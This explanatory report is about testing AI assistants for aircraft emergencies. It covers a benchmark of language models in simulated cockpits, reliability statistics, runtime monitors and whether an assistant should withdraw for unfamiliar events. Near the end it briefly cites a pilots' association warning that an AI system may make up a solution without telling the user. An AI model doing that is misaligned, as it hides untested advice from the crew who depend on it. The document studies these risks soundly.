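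Yuan and colleagues wrote 12 scenario templates from the emergency procedures in the two aircraft's handbooks. They varied details such as which engine had failed, how the switches were set and whether a reset worked, which gave 73 tasks. They also attached 259 safety constraints, many of which repeat the same 40 rules. These rules forbid, for example, shutting down the working engine or opening the cabin vents before an electrical fire is out.

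To succeed, a model must meet every goal of the task without ever breaking a safety constraint. A violation still counts if the model later undoes the dangerous action, and the software doesn't alert the model when it breaks a rule. Each model tried each task three times, for a total of 73 × 3 × 12 = 2,628 runs, of which 1,024 (39%) succeeded.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 72.6%. It succeeded in all three runs on 39 of the 73 tasks, or 53.4%. If every run had an independent 72.6% chance of success, the model would have done this on about 38% of the tasks. The actual figure is higher because the model handled some emergencies well almost every time and others badly, as the table shows.

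| Aircraft | Emergency | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna | Engine failure in flight, restart | 10 | 73% |
| Cessna | Engine fire | 2 | 100% |
| Cessna | Engine failure just after take-off | 2 | 33% |
| Cessna | Landing without engine power | 8 | 92% |
| Cessna | Electrical fire | 10 | 47% |
| Cessna | High or low voltage | 4 | 42% |
| Piper | Engine failure in flight, shutdown | 12 | 97% |
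| Piper | Engine failure during take-off | 11 | 91% |
| Piper | Emergency extension of the landing gear | 3 | 44% |
| Piper | Engine fire | 4 | 8% |
| Piper | Alternator failure | 5 | 93% |
| Piper | Propeller turning too fast | 2 | 67% |

The overall score depends on how many tasks each emergency has. If all 12 templates counted equally, GPT-5.6 Sol would score 65.6%. An airline could learn little from either average about the Piper's engine fire, where the model succeeded in only one of 12 runs.

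### How the models failed

Of the 1,604 failed runs, 1,068 met every critical goal but missed at least one other goal. Another 516 missed a critical goal, and 20 met all the goals but broke a safety constraint. In total, 296 runs broke a safety constraint, and 276 of those also missed at least one goal.

In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to an electrical fire in a Cessna by switching off most of the equipment and using the extinguisher, but it left the standby battery armed because it treated this as normal. The fire kept burning. The model checked the warnings five more times, and the fire warning was on each time, but the model interpreted it as a light that might stay on until someone reset it. It then opened the vents, restored the electrical power and ended the run. A written quiz on the procedure might not have exposed this mistake.

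Yuan and colleagues also gave six of the models 1,200 multiple-choice questions on aviation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.5-397B had similar scores, but Qwen succeeded in the cockpit less than half as often as DeepSeek. Knowledge tests are therefore a poor substitute for making a model carry out the procedure.

The researchers read the reasoning behind 557 failed runs by four of the models. In 54% of them, the model gave no reason for omitting a step it had carried out in another run of the same kind of emergency, or for changing a correct setting to a wrong one. In 39%, the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook. For example, three of the four models closed a flap on the Piper's burning engine to starve the fire of air, although the handbook requires the flap to be open.

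The models had no handbook and relied on what they had learned in training. An assistant that searches manuals would probably avoid some of the reasoned mistakes, such as the one about the flap. It is less clear that a handbook would prevent a model from skipping a step it had already shown it could recall. A developer could test this by running the same tasks with and without a handbook.

The results date from around September 2026, and newer models released since then may do better. None of the 12 models came from Anthropic. Yuan and colleagues plan to release the tasks and the simulated cockpit, which would let others test newer models under the same conditions.

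### Events without a procedure

Yuan and colleagues traced every goal and safety constraint to a passage in a handbook. This makes the scoring easy to check, because anyone who disagrees with a result can look up the passage. But the benchmark therefore cannot include an event for which the handbook has no procedure. A perfect score would show that a model could carry out 12 procedures in two aircraft, but not that it could help when no procedure applied.

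The method also excludes emergencies that no known sequence of actions can solve. Before accepting a task, the researchers checked that a reference program could reach every goal safely. A task based on United 232, which lost all hydraulics, would have failed that check because nobody had a reliable way to land the aircraft. An assistant might still have given the crew useful advice, but that advice could not earn credit on a benchmark of this kind.

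Testers who rely on a handbook can mark good advice as wrong. In 2008, a developer could have built a similar benchmark from the A320 handbook and included the failure of both engines at 3,000 feet. An assistant that skipped most of the checklist's engine restart attempts and moved quickly to the steps for landing on water could have failed the task, even though its advice would have suited US Airways 1549 better than the official checklist.

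Testers can score what happens to the aircraft instead of which procedure the pilots follow. In the LISA trial, pilots passed the second scenario if they climbed high enough to clear the mountains, whatever procedure they followed. This method works for events with no checklist if the simulator is realistic enough to calculate the consequences of the pilots' actions.

### Designing a test with withheld scenarios

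To test an assistant on unanticipated events, a developer needs scenarios written by people who did not help design it. These writers should not see the developer's event list, or they may produce variations on it. They should have different backgrounds, like the panels that draw up event lists. Maintenance engineers know which systems share a pipe or a wire, while cabin crew and controllers see problems that never appear on a cockpit display.

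The writers can also use incidents that happened after the model's training ended, which it is less likely to recognise. A model may have been trained on many accounts of US Airways 1549, so it could give good advice by recognising the accident. If the writers use an older accident, they can change the aircraft, the place and the order of events, though a capable model might still recognise it.

The developer should hand over a frozen version of the assistant before anyone reveals a scenario. The simulator also needs separate staff, because an engineer who adds a new kind of failure to it will learn what the test contains. After the test, the scenario writers and the developer can compare the scenarios with the original event list. The results below are invented.

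| Relation to the developer's list | Scenarios | Acceptable advice |
|---|---|---|
| Event listed in the same phase | 24 | 23 (96%) |
| Listed events in a new phase or combination | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Event not listed | 6 | 2 (33%) |
| Total | 40 | 32 (80%) |

The 80% total hides the assistant's poor results on the events the test was meant to examine, so the developer should report each row separately. The six unlisted events also prove that the list was incomplete, regardless of how well the assistant handled them. With only six such events, the 33% is a very rough estimate.

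Scoring is harder than in a test based on a handbook because the test writers must decide beforehand which outcomes are acceptable, and experts may disagree. Zhang and colleagues asked four pilots where they would divert if a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The four preferred Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife. In the main study, 31 of 32 pilots chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer than Faro. If the researchers had used the first four pilots' answers as the standard, they would have marked nearly everyone in the main study wrong.

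It may be easier to agree on which advice would be dangerous, such as shutting down the only working engine or sending the crew to an airport they cannot reach. Judges can then assess the remaining advice without knowing whether it came from the assistant or a human expert. They should also accept a clear warning that the event is outside the assistant's competence, if the crew receives it in time to act.

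A single run of each scenario is not enough to test an assistant. In AeroCopilotBench, 268 of the 876 model-task pairs succeeded in some of their three runs and failed in others. A withheld scenario can surprise a pilot only once, so a developer could run every scenario repeatedly without a crew and reserve some of them for trials with pilots.

Those trials should include the confusion of a real emergency. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) used rare, unfamiliar or hard-to-explain events to surprise pilots, and sudden, loud or threatening ones to startle them. A trial of an assistant could use both kinds of event and compare crews with and without the assistant. Zhang and colleagues needed a group without recommendations to find that recommendations made pilots more likely to overlook the traffic at Hanover. Pilots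 who have finished must also keep the scenarios secret, or later crews will know what to expect.

Withheld scenarios lose their value once the developer has seen them. If the developer fixes how the assistant handles the six unlisted events and repeats the test, a perfect score would show that the fixes worked, but the assistant might do just as badly on six new unlisted events as it did on the first six. The scenario writers would need to produce a new set for each major version, which is expensive, and they could still include only events they had thought of or found in records.

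## What statistics can say about events not yet seen

A test with withheld scenarios may contain only a handful of events that the developer never listed, too few to estimate how well the assistant would handle others. Statistical methods can help estimate how often an assistant may still fail when it has no recorded failures, and how often crews will meet a type of event that nobody has recorded. Both estimates need a sample that resembles real operation.

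### The rule of three

Assume that an assistant has the same probability *p* of giving bad advice in every case, and that testers draw *n* cases independently from the situations crews really meet. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would leave only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

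p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small.

AeroCopilotBench has 73 tasks. If a model passed each of them once, the bound would be 3 ÷ 73, or about 4%, so the model might still fail as often as one time in 25. Even this bound is too low, because the tasks are variations on 12 templates. If a model that passes one variation nearly always passes the others, the 73 results provide little more evidence than 12 would, and the bound rises to about 22%.

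Regulators limit catastrophic failures to one per billion hours. For that limit, the rule requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, 1,000 years. The limit for major failures is one per 100,000 hours. If someone checked the advice, the same fleet could complete the hours required for that limit in about five weeks.

### Why more testing does not reach one in a billion

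In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, testers would wait 1.1 million years for a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000.

The two NASA researchers then examined ways to shorten the wait. With a reliability growth model, testers fix each fault they find and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

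Redundancy looks more promising, but much of its benefit depends on programs failing independently. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, however, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Very reliable programs can't practically be tested for independence, because versions that fail together once in ten million hours would probably show no joint failure in 100 years of testing. Language models that learned from the same manuals and accident reports are also unlikely to fail independently.

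Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also concluded that no existing method could demonstrate such reliability for complex software. They did not think the target excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

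Testing brings diminishing returns because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the software less. After 40 failures, one command and control system had been tested for 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

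Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely and are quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, they calculate that testing would take 1.3 years. They set such systems aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, but an assistant's emergency advice fits the exception rather well.

Suppose crews need emergency advice once in 10,000 flight hours, and the assistant is allowed to give bad advice once in ten million hours, the limit for hazardous failures. It can then be wrong in one emergency in 1,000, and 3,000 tests without an error would be enough to show that it meets this limit. A simulator could easily run 3,000 emergencies. Judging all the answers would be much harder, as would choosing emergencies in the proportions in which they really occur, including the ones nobody has listed.

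### Adding prior confidence

An assessor usually knows something about software before testing it. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. A prior that strongly favors low failure rates can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but there may be little evidence for it.

Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can justify, such as 90% confidence that the software fails less than once in 10,000 uses. The assessor then calculates the least favourable result across all priors that fit those beliefs.

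*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much the number of tests required can depend on details of the prior that nobody has justified. In its example, the software must have a 99% probability of handling its next 46 uses correctly. An assessor who starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely needs 4,602 tests without a failure. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the ranges.

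The method gives much stronger results if the assessor can justify some probability that the software has no faults. The table applies the paper's formula to software that has passed a given number of tests and must now handle the same number of real uses. The calculation requires no assumption about how often the software fails if it has faults.

| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Guaranteed probability of no failure in the real uses |
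|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 97.4% |
| 99% | 99.7% |

So, unlike in Butler and Finelli's calculation, the tests need not supply all the evidence. But the benefit fades when the software must run for much longer than it has been tested. The guaranteed probability then drops back towards the prior confidence, however many tests the software has passed. Salako and Muhammad accept that the prior must strongly influence the result at very high levels of reliability.

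A single failure proves that the software has faults, which reduces the guarantee in the table to zero. To keep some guarantee after a failure, the assessor also needs evidence that the software would rarely fail even if it were imperfect. Such evidence might come from its record elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code or the quality of the development process.

The best model on AeroCopilotBench failed more than a quarter of its runs, so nobody could justify a prior belief that a current language model has no faults. That belief is easier to justify for a small, formally verified program that blocks dangerous advice.

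The test records also need enough detail to separate the assistant's needless warnings from its missing ones. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a car's safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor would have to guess how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that even a cautious attempt to use such data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

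### Estimating how often a new type of event will occur

Comparing the lists of two expert panels gives an estimate of how many types of event are missing. Good–Turing estimation gives the chance that the next event will belong to a missing type. It dates back to work by Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The formula is short:

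chance of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ events recorded

Suppose we pick one event at random from a record of 2,000. Its type is absent from the other 1,999 only if that type appears exactly once in the full record. If 60 types appear once, the chance of picking one of those events is 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3%. The next event is in almost the same position relative to the whole record, so it has about a 3% chance of being a new type.

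If crews encountered one recordable event in every 100 flights, they would encounter a new type of event about once in 3,300 flights. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would encounter a new type every three or four days.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's average squared error at no more than 0.618 ÷ n in the worst case, where n is the number of events observed. For 2,000 events, that is a typical error of at most 1.8 percentage points, so in an unfavourable case the true figure behind an estimate of 3% could easily be 1% or 5%.

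The estimate is least useful when it is very low. If every type in the record has appeared at least twice, the formula gives zero, although the record could well be missing a type that accounts for one in a million events. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator can keep its error small relative to the unseen share for every possible distribution of events. A developer therefore has to assume something about how common and rare events are distributed.

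### How finely to divide events into types

The answer also depends on what counts as a type. The invented figures below sort the same 2,000 events in five ways.

| Basis for sorting | Types seen once | Chance that the next event is new |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft system involved | 2 | 0.1% |
| Event | 60 | 3% |
| Event and flight phase | 240 | 12% |
| Event, flight phase and weather | 700 | 35% |
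| Every recorded detail | 2,000 | 100% |

A developer who wanted a reassuring number could choose the first row. A more useful rule is to treat two events as separate types whenever the crew would need different advice for them. The failure of one engine and the failure of both would then be separate types, but engine failures on different days of the week would count as the same type. Pilots would have to decide which events need different advice, preferably before anyone calculates the estimate.

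Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. The share of the data in categories with too few examples grew when they divided 14 activities, such as walking, into 78 combinations of activity, sensor angle and intensity of movement. In a second set of motion data, with still finer categories, about 95% of the data was in categories with fewer than five examples. The result was the same for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

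The match is weak evidence for Pal and colleagues' interpretation that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning, because they chose how finely to divide the data, and other divisions would have given other percentages. They also treated each category's share of the data as its true probability, which gives a category with no data a probability of zero. The 95% therefore excludes categories that nobody has recorded, although the paper presents its measure as a Good–Turing method.

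### How driving researchers judge a catalogue of scenarios

Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem. They sort recorded traffic into scenario types, such as a lane change or emergency braking, and need to know when they have collected enough. *In the Driver's Seat (2026)*, a study of several companies, found that practitioners still have no reliable way to tell whether the scenarios they test are comprehensive enough.

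*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats the question in its title as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets of football stickers a child must buy to complete an album. The method takes the known scenario types with their frequencies and adds one imaginary undiscovered type. A program then draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times to find how many draws are enough in 95% of the runs.

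If all the known types are more common than the imaginary type, about 3,000 draws are enough when the imaginary type makes up one scenario in 1,000, and about 30,000 when it makes up one in 10,000. These results are close to the rule of three because finding the rarest type takes the longest. In a city example with many very rare known types, the program needed about 46,000 draws even when the imaginary type made up one scenario in 1,000. Hauer and colleagues invented three of their four sets of frequencies, including the set for the city example.

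Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, found that the number of known types matters, although others concluded that it made little difference. Roßberg's team used a neural network to sort the same recordings of German motorway traffic into catalogues of different sizes, then calculated how many samples each catalogue would need to include an unknown type that made up one in 1,000 samples.

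| Categories | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

With about 14,000 samples, the researchers could call only the 64-category catalogue complete by this standard, although the traffic was the same for all three. These numbers are approximate because Roßberg and colleagues ran far fewer simulations than their own accuracy rule required. They had also balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right were about equally common. "One in 1,000" therefore refers to the balanced data, not to real traffic.

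Another weakness of the method is that it adds only one imaginary type. In one example, Hauer and colleagues conclude from 50,000 samples, with 99% confidence, that no undiscovered type has a frequency of one in 10,000 or more. The chance of missing one particular type of that frequency is about 0.7%, but if there were 100 such types, the chance of missing at least one would be about 49%.

Analysts can also draw a saturation curve, which plots the number of types found against the number of scenarios recorded, and stop collecting when it flattens. The slope at the end is roughly the Good–Turing estimate, so an estimate of 3% means about three new types in the next 100 events. The curve can look flat too early. In an invented motorway example from Hauer and colleagues, the average rise of about one new type per 1,600 samples would be hard to see on a chart, even though the catalogue triples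 from 15 types after 1,000 samples to 45 after 50,000.

The same arithmetic applies to flights, but the data are harder to get. A car on a motorway produces a new scenario every few seconds. If one flight in 100 has an event on which an assistant might advise, collecting 30,000 events would take three million flights. Voluntary incident reports are easier to obtain, but how often an event appears in them can differ greatly from how often it happens in operation. Automatic flight recordings would be a better sample of events that sensors can detect, though they would miss a sick passenger or a misunderstood radio call.

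### What a software update or a new route changes

All these estimates assume that events are independent and that the environment stays the same. Estimates about failures also assume that the system does not change. An airline weakens the assumption about the system when it updates the assistant, and the assumption about the environment when it opens a route.

| Assumption | After a software update | On a new route |
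|---|---|---|
| Independent events | One new fault can affect every aircraft at once | Flights share the same airport, weather and controllers, so problems cluster |
| Stable environment | Mostly holds, though crews may use the assistant differently | Fails, because terrain, procedures and accents may all differ |
| Unchanged system | Fails, so the old record describes a different assistant | Holds, but new inputs may expose old faults |

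After an update, the developer can keep most of the event catalogue, because engines and weather do not depend on the assistant's software. But the record of the assistant's good and bad advice loses value. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. Even when a fix is meant to remove one fault, the developer needs a long run without failures to be confident that it added no others.

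Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper describes earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that, after a developer fixes a fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. In the example that needed 4,602 clean tests, one failure raises the total to 9,229. This approach still assumes that the update did no harm. A developer who puts a new language model in the same assistant would have little reason to assume this, because the new model may answer every question differently.

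A new route mainly makes the event catalogue less complete. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of mountains. Similarly, if an airline's 3% estimate comes from 2,000 events recorded on short flights over Europe, it doesn't apply to the airline's first service across the Pacific.

Estimating performance separately for each situation can help when only the mix of situations changes. *CUBICS* (2026) does this for automated driving. If an assistant misunderstands 1% of radio calls with good reception and 5% with poor reception on its old routes, a developer can recalculate the average for a new route where poor reception is more common. This doesn't work for a situation that never occurred on the old routes.

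Dependence between events can distort the estimates even when conditions stay the same. If one storm leads ten crews to report the same unusual fault, that type appears ten times in the record, although in effect it has happened only once. The formula therefore doesn't count it among the types seen once, and the estimate of unseen types is too low. Analysts can reduce this error by counting the ten reports as one event.

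A long run of successful tests can be weak evidence if the tests may not be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that as successes accumulate, a sceptical assessor's confidence that the software meets its reliability target can rise, peak and then fall towards zero. The assessor can explain a very long run in two ways. Either the software almost never fails, or it fails too often but its successes come in long streaks. Software that only just met the target, and failed independently, would probably have failed by then, so streaks can become the better explanation. The developer would need separate evidence that the tests differ from one another.

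### When many rare events add up

Types of event that are each very rare can together be too common to ignore. If 10,000 types each make up one event in a million, together they account for 1% of all events. In a record of 50,000 events, about 490 of these types would appear, nearly all of them once. The Good–Turing estimate would correctly put the share of events whose types are missing from the record at about 0.95%.

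If the developer writes and tests perfect guidance for all 490, the share of events without guidance falls from 1% to 0.95%. Crews would hardly notice the difference, despite the great deal of work involved. Statisticians call this pattern heavy-tailed. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if dangerous driving situations follow it, finding enough of them before release may cost more than any developer can afford.

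Rare events can also cause most of an assistant's mistakes. If an assistant gives bad advice in 0.1% of familiar events and 30% of new ones, and new ones make up 3% of the total, its overall error rate is

0.97 × 0.1% + 0.03 × 30% ≈ 1.0%

About 90% of the mistakes come from the 3% of events that are new. Halving the error rate on new events would therefore cut total mistakes by about 45%, compared with about 5% for halving it on familiar events. The 30% error rate for new events is invented, and a developer could estimate the real rate only by testing the assistant on events it was not built for.

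An airline could limit the harm by introducing an assistant gradually. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper describes work by Bishop and colleagues on self-driving cars, in which a small fleet operates first and its safe record supports each expansion. Fewer people are at risk while the evidence is weak, but the evidence also grows slowly. Ten aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take ten years to reach 300,000 hours, which a fleet of 1,000 would reach in five weeks.

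## Detecting and handling unfamiliar events in flight

Even with careful testing, some crew will eventually meet an event that nobody anticipated. The developer can still limit the harm if software detects the unfamiliar situation during the flight. This requires a detector that catches most unfamiliar events without constant false alarms, and a plan for what the assistant does after detecting one.

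Between July 2020 and May 2021, the European regulator EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied a neural network that looks for nearby aircraft in camera images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes checking that inputs fit the expected distribution as "an essential prerequisite to guarantee performance on unseen data". Good test results are weak evidence of how a network will perform on inputs of a different kind.

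In its concept paper, EASA expects developers to do at least one of three things: monitor whether inputs fall outside the ODD or the OD, keep the AI component working as intended outside the ODD, or keep the whole system safe outside the OD. For example, if a noisy microphone took an assistant outside its ODD, conventional software could prompt the pilot to type the instruction. EASA accepts that the system cannot do its job outside the OD, but still expects alerts and procedures for the crew.

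### Checking conditions against the ODD

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares measurements with ranges the developer specified and rejects the input if any value lies outside its range. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues built one for a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. It checks six values, including the distance to the runway (0.08 to 3 nautical miles) and the bank angle (up to 10 degrees either way). Because the monitor consists of plain rules, engineers can verify it much more easily than they can verify the network.

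The ODD in this study also required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the monitor could not check this because the images came with no weather data. A monitor for a flight assistant would have the same limits. If the ODD excluded flight with both engines stopped, the monitor could detect that at once, but it could not detect a change in something missing from the ODD, such as the controller's accent.

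### Comparing inputs with the training data

An out-of-distribution detector learns what the training data look like, so it needs no list of operating conditions. Dario and colleagues measured four properties of every training image: brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. They set limits that cut off the most extreme values of each property, such as the outermost 1%. In use, the detector rejects an image if any of its four values falls outside the limits.

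The team also built a monitor that checks the network's internal values. For each runway that the network found correctly in training, they recorded the values in the last layer before the output, then grouped similar sets of values and drew a box around each group. The monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside all the boxes, so it can catch an ordinary-looking image that the network processes in an unusual way.

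The test of the monitors used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from the network's training data. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images. The percentages below are derived from the published results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Out-of-distribution | 19% | 20% | 19% |
| Inside the network | 11% | 20% | 8% |
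| All three | 41% | 48% | 39% |

The three monitors together did only slightly better than chance. They rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The error rate among the images they accepted was still 17.7%. The monitor inside the network was the most selective, catching nearly twice as many errors as rejecting the same number of images at random would have.

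This comparison penalizes the ODD monitor for rejecting conditions outside the design when the network's answer is right, even though the monitor is supposed to reject them. But a pilot would still lose the function with each rejection. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

In a second test, the team degraded the images. In the heaviest fog, the out-of-distribution detector caught 96% of the errors, but only by rejecting 95% of all images. A medium level of frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 38.6%, but the detector rejected about as many images as it had without the blur and caught only 16% of the errors. The blur evidently changed the images in ways that barely affected the four properties.

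The detector also checks each property separately, so a similar detector in a flight assistant would not flag a new combination of familiar events, such as an engine failure with a runway change.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, tried a more detailed check of the internal state of a network that locates the corners of a runway. They broke the network's internal values down into 512 recurring patterns, some of which respond to runway markings and edges and others to the style of the image. A simple classifier then rejects the image unless enough of the relevant patterns are active.

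Using just 34 of the patterns, the classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.96, which means that, given one image with a runway and one without, it rates the one with the runway higher 96% of the time. This differs from a detection rate, which depends on the threshold the developer chooses to balance missed cases against false alarms. The test was fairly easy because the researchers made the unfamiliar images by cropping out all four corners of the runway. An image of a runway with a lorry parked on it would have been harder to classify.

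### Why most alarms would be false

Even a much better detector would give mostly false alarms if unfamiliar events are rare. Suppose one flight in 10,000 has an unfamiliar event, and a detector catches 95% of these events but gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary flights. In a million flights, it would give 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be true. A pilot who made 500 flights a year would get about five false alarms a year and a true one roughly every 21 years, and would probably learn to ignore all the alarms.

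Improving detection hardly helps, because catching all 100 events would add only five true alarms. The developer has to reduce the false ones.

| Ordinary flights with a false alarm | False alarms per million flights | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

These rates are per flight, but a detector may check many times during a flight, for example 120 times if it checks once a minute for two hours. To keep false alarms to 1% of those flights, it could raise a false alarm on only about one check in 12,000, assuming the checks are independent. The most selective monitor in the runway study wrongly rejected one correct answer in 12. Successive checks in flight resemble each other, which would ease the requirement somewhat, but the gap is still very large.

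One remedy is to run the detector only when the crew ask for advice or the aircraft gives an alert. If that happens on one flight in 100, a million flights would produce 10,000 events, 100 of them unfamiliar. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per event, the detector would give 99 false alarms and 95 true ones, and crews might take alarms seriously at that ratio. But it would miss an event that nobody had noticed, such as the low engine reading in the LISA trial.

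### Switching to a simpler system

Runtime assurance avoids part of this problem because it only has to detect that the aircraft is getting close to danger, not that an event is unfamiliar. The usual design, called Simplex, has a complex controller that is not fully verified, a simple one that is verified, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second when necessary. *GURU* (2026) traces the idea to work by Sha in 2001 and mentions later uses in flight control and spacecraft.

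The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the aircraft. Suppose a learned controller is descending at 25 feet per second and must not go below 500 feet. If the simple controller needs two seconds to take over and six more to level off at a steady rate, the aircraft loses 2 × 25 + 6 × 12.5 = 125 feet. The monitor must therefore switch at 625 feet or higher. The monitor works the same way whether the cause is a software fault, a misread instruction or something nobody has thought of.

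*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design as a complement to testing and proof, neither of which can guarantee that a system will encounter only what its developers anticipated. Testing and proof must still supply the monitor's thresholds and safety rules. The calculation above, for example, depends on the six-second figure. The simple controller could not have levelled the aircraft after damage like that on United 232.

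The system may also switch controllers unnecessarily. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one so that the complex one reaches the limit less often. Engineers would have to check that this link cannot carry a fault between the controllers.

The design suits an assistant less well than a controller, because there is no way to measure how close advice is to being dangerous. A developer could use, as the simple function, a conventional program that displays the handbook's checklist for the current alert. This would protect the crew from invented advice about events the handbook covers. But the program would have nothing to display for an event with no checklist, and on US Airways 1549 it would have displayed the checklist written for high altitude.

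### Whether the assistant should withdraw

If an assistant stops giving advice when a detector reports an unfamiliar event, the crew lose its help when they may need it most. If it continues, they may follow untested advice. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns that an AI system may stop answering at the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), or make up a solution without telling the user.

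The argument for withdrawing the assistant is that a busy crew may not notice bad advice. In the diversion study, most pilots who received only recommendations overlooked the traffic at Hanover, even without smoke or alarms to distract them. Without the assistant, the crew would use methods they have practised.

However, losing the assistant in the middle of an emergency gives the crew another problem. Alves and colleagues observe that engineers have long assumed that disconnecting automation is safe, and that safety assessments mostly leave out the pilots' side of the handover. Advice on an unfamiliar event may also be right. In the runway study, the network gave the correct answer for 78% of the images that the ODD monitor rejected.

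The better choice depends on how good the crew are without help and how much bad advice harms them. Suppose that crews handle 70% of unfamiliar events well on their own, 90% with good advice and 40% with bad advice. If *p* is the share of advice that is good, continuing is better when

0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) > 0.7

which means when *p* is above 60%. If a warning made crews check the advice more carefully, so that they handled 55% of events well despite bad advice, *p* would need to be only about 43%. These figures are invented. A developer could estimate real ones from trials with withheld scenarios, in which some crews keep the assistant, some lose it and some get advice with a warning.

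There are also several designs between full advice and silence.

| Response to an unfamiliar event | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Facts only, such as nearby airports and runway lengths | Choosing which facts to show can still steer the crew |
| General priorities: control the aircraft, decide where to land, tell air traffic control | Pilots already know them |
| The closest known procedure, with the differences marked | The closest procedure may be the wrong one |
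| Full advice with a statement of uncertainty | The stated uncertainty may be wrong |

Facts are probably the safest of these, since the crew can use them whatever they decide to do. However, a damaged aircraft may give false readings. Reminders of general priorities, such as to keep flying the aircraft, might help a crew who have become absorbed in a fault, even if they may seem obvious.

It is hard to make an assistant state its uncertainty accurately. Dario and colleagues note that neural networks are often too confident when they are wrong. A developer can use listed events to check whether the assistant is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence, but has no such results for unlisted events.

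Telling the crew why the assistant is uncertain would also help. EASA distinguishes uncertainty caused by randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, from uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge, where the training data did not cover part of the ODD or the ODD itself needs revision. The crew can ask a controller to repeat a radio call that was unclear because of noise, but asking the assistant again will not help if it has no tested guidance for the event.

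Crews will tolerate more false alarms with some responses than with others. A small label saying that the advice is untested does little harm if it appears unnecessarily, but withdrawing the assistant during an ordinary engine failure could do a lot of harm. A developer could therefore set a low threshold for showing the label and a much higher one for withdrawing the assistant.

### The first emergency use of Garmin Autoland

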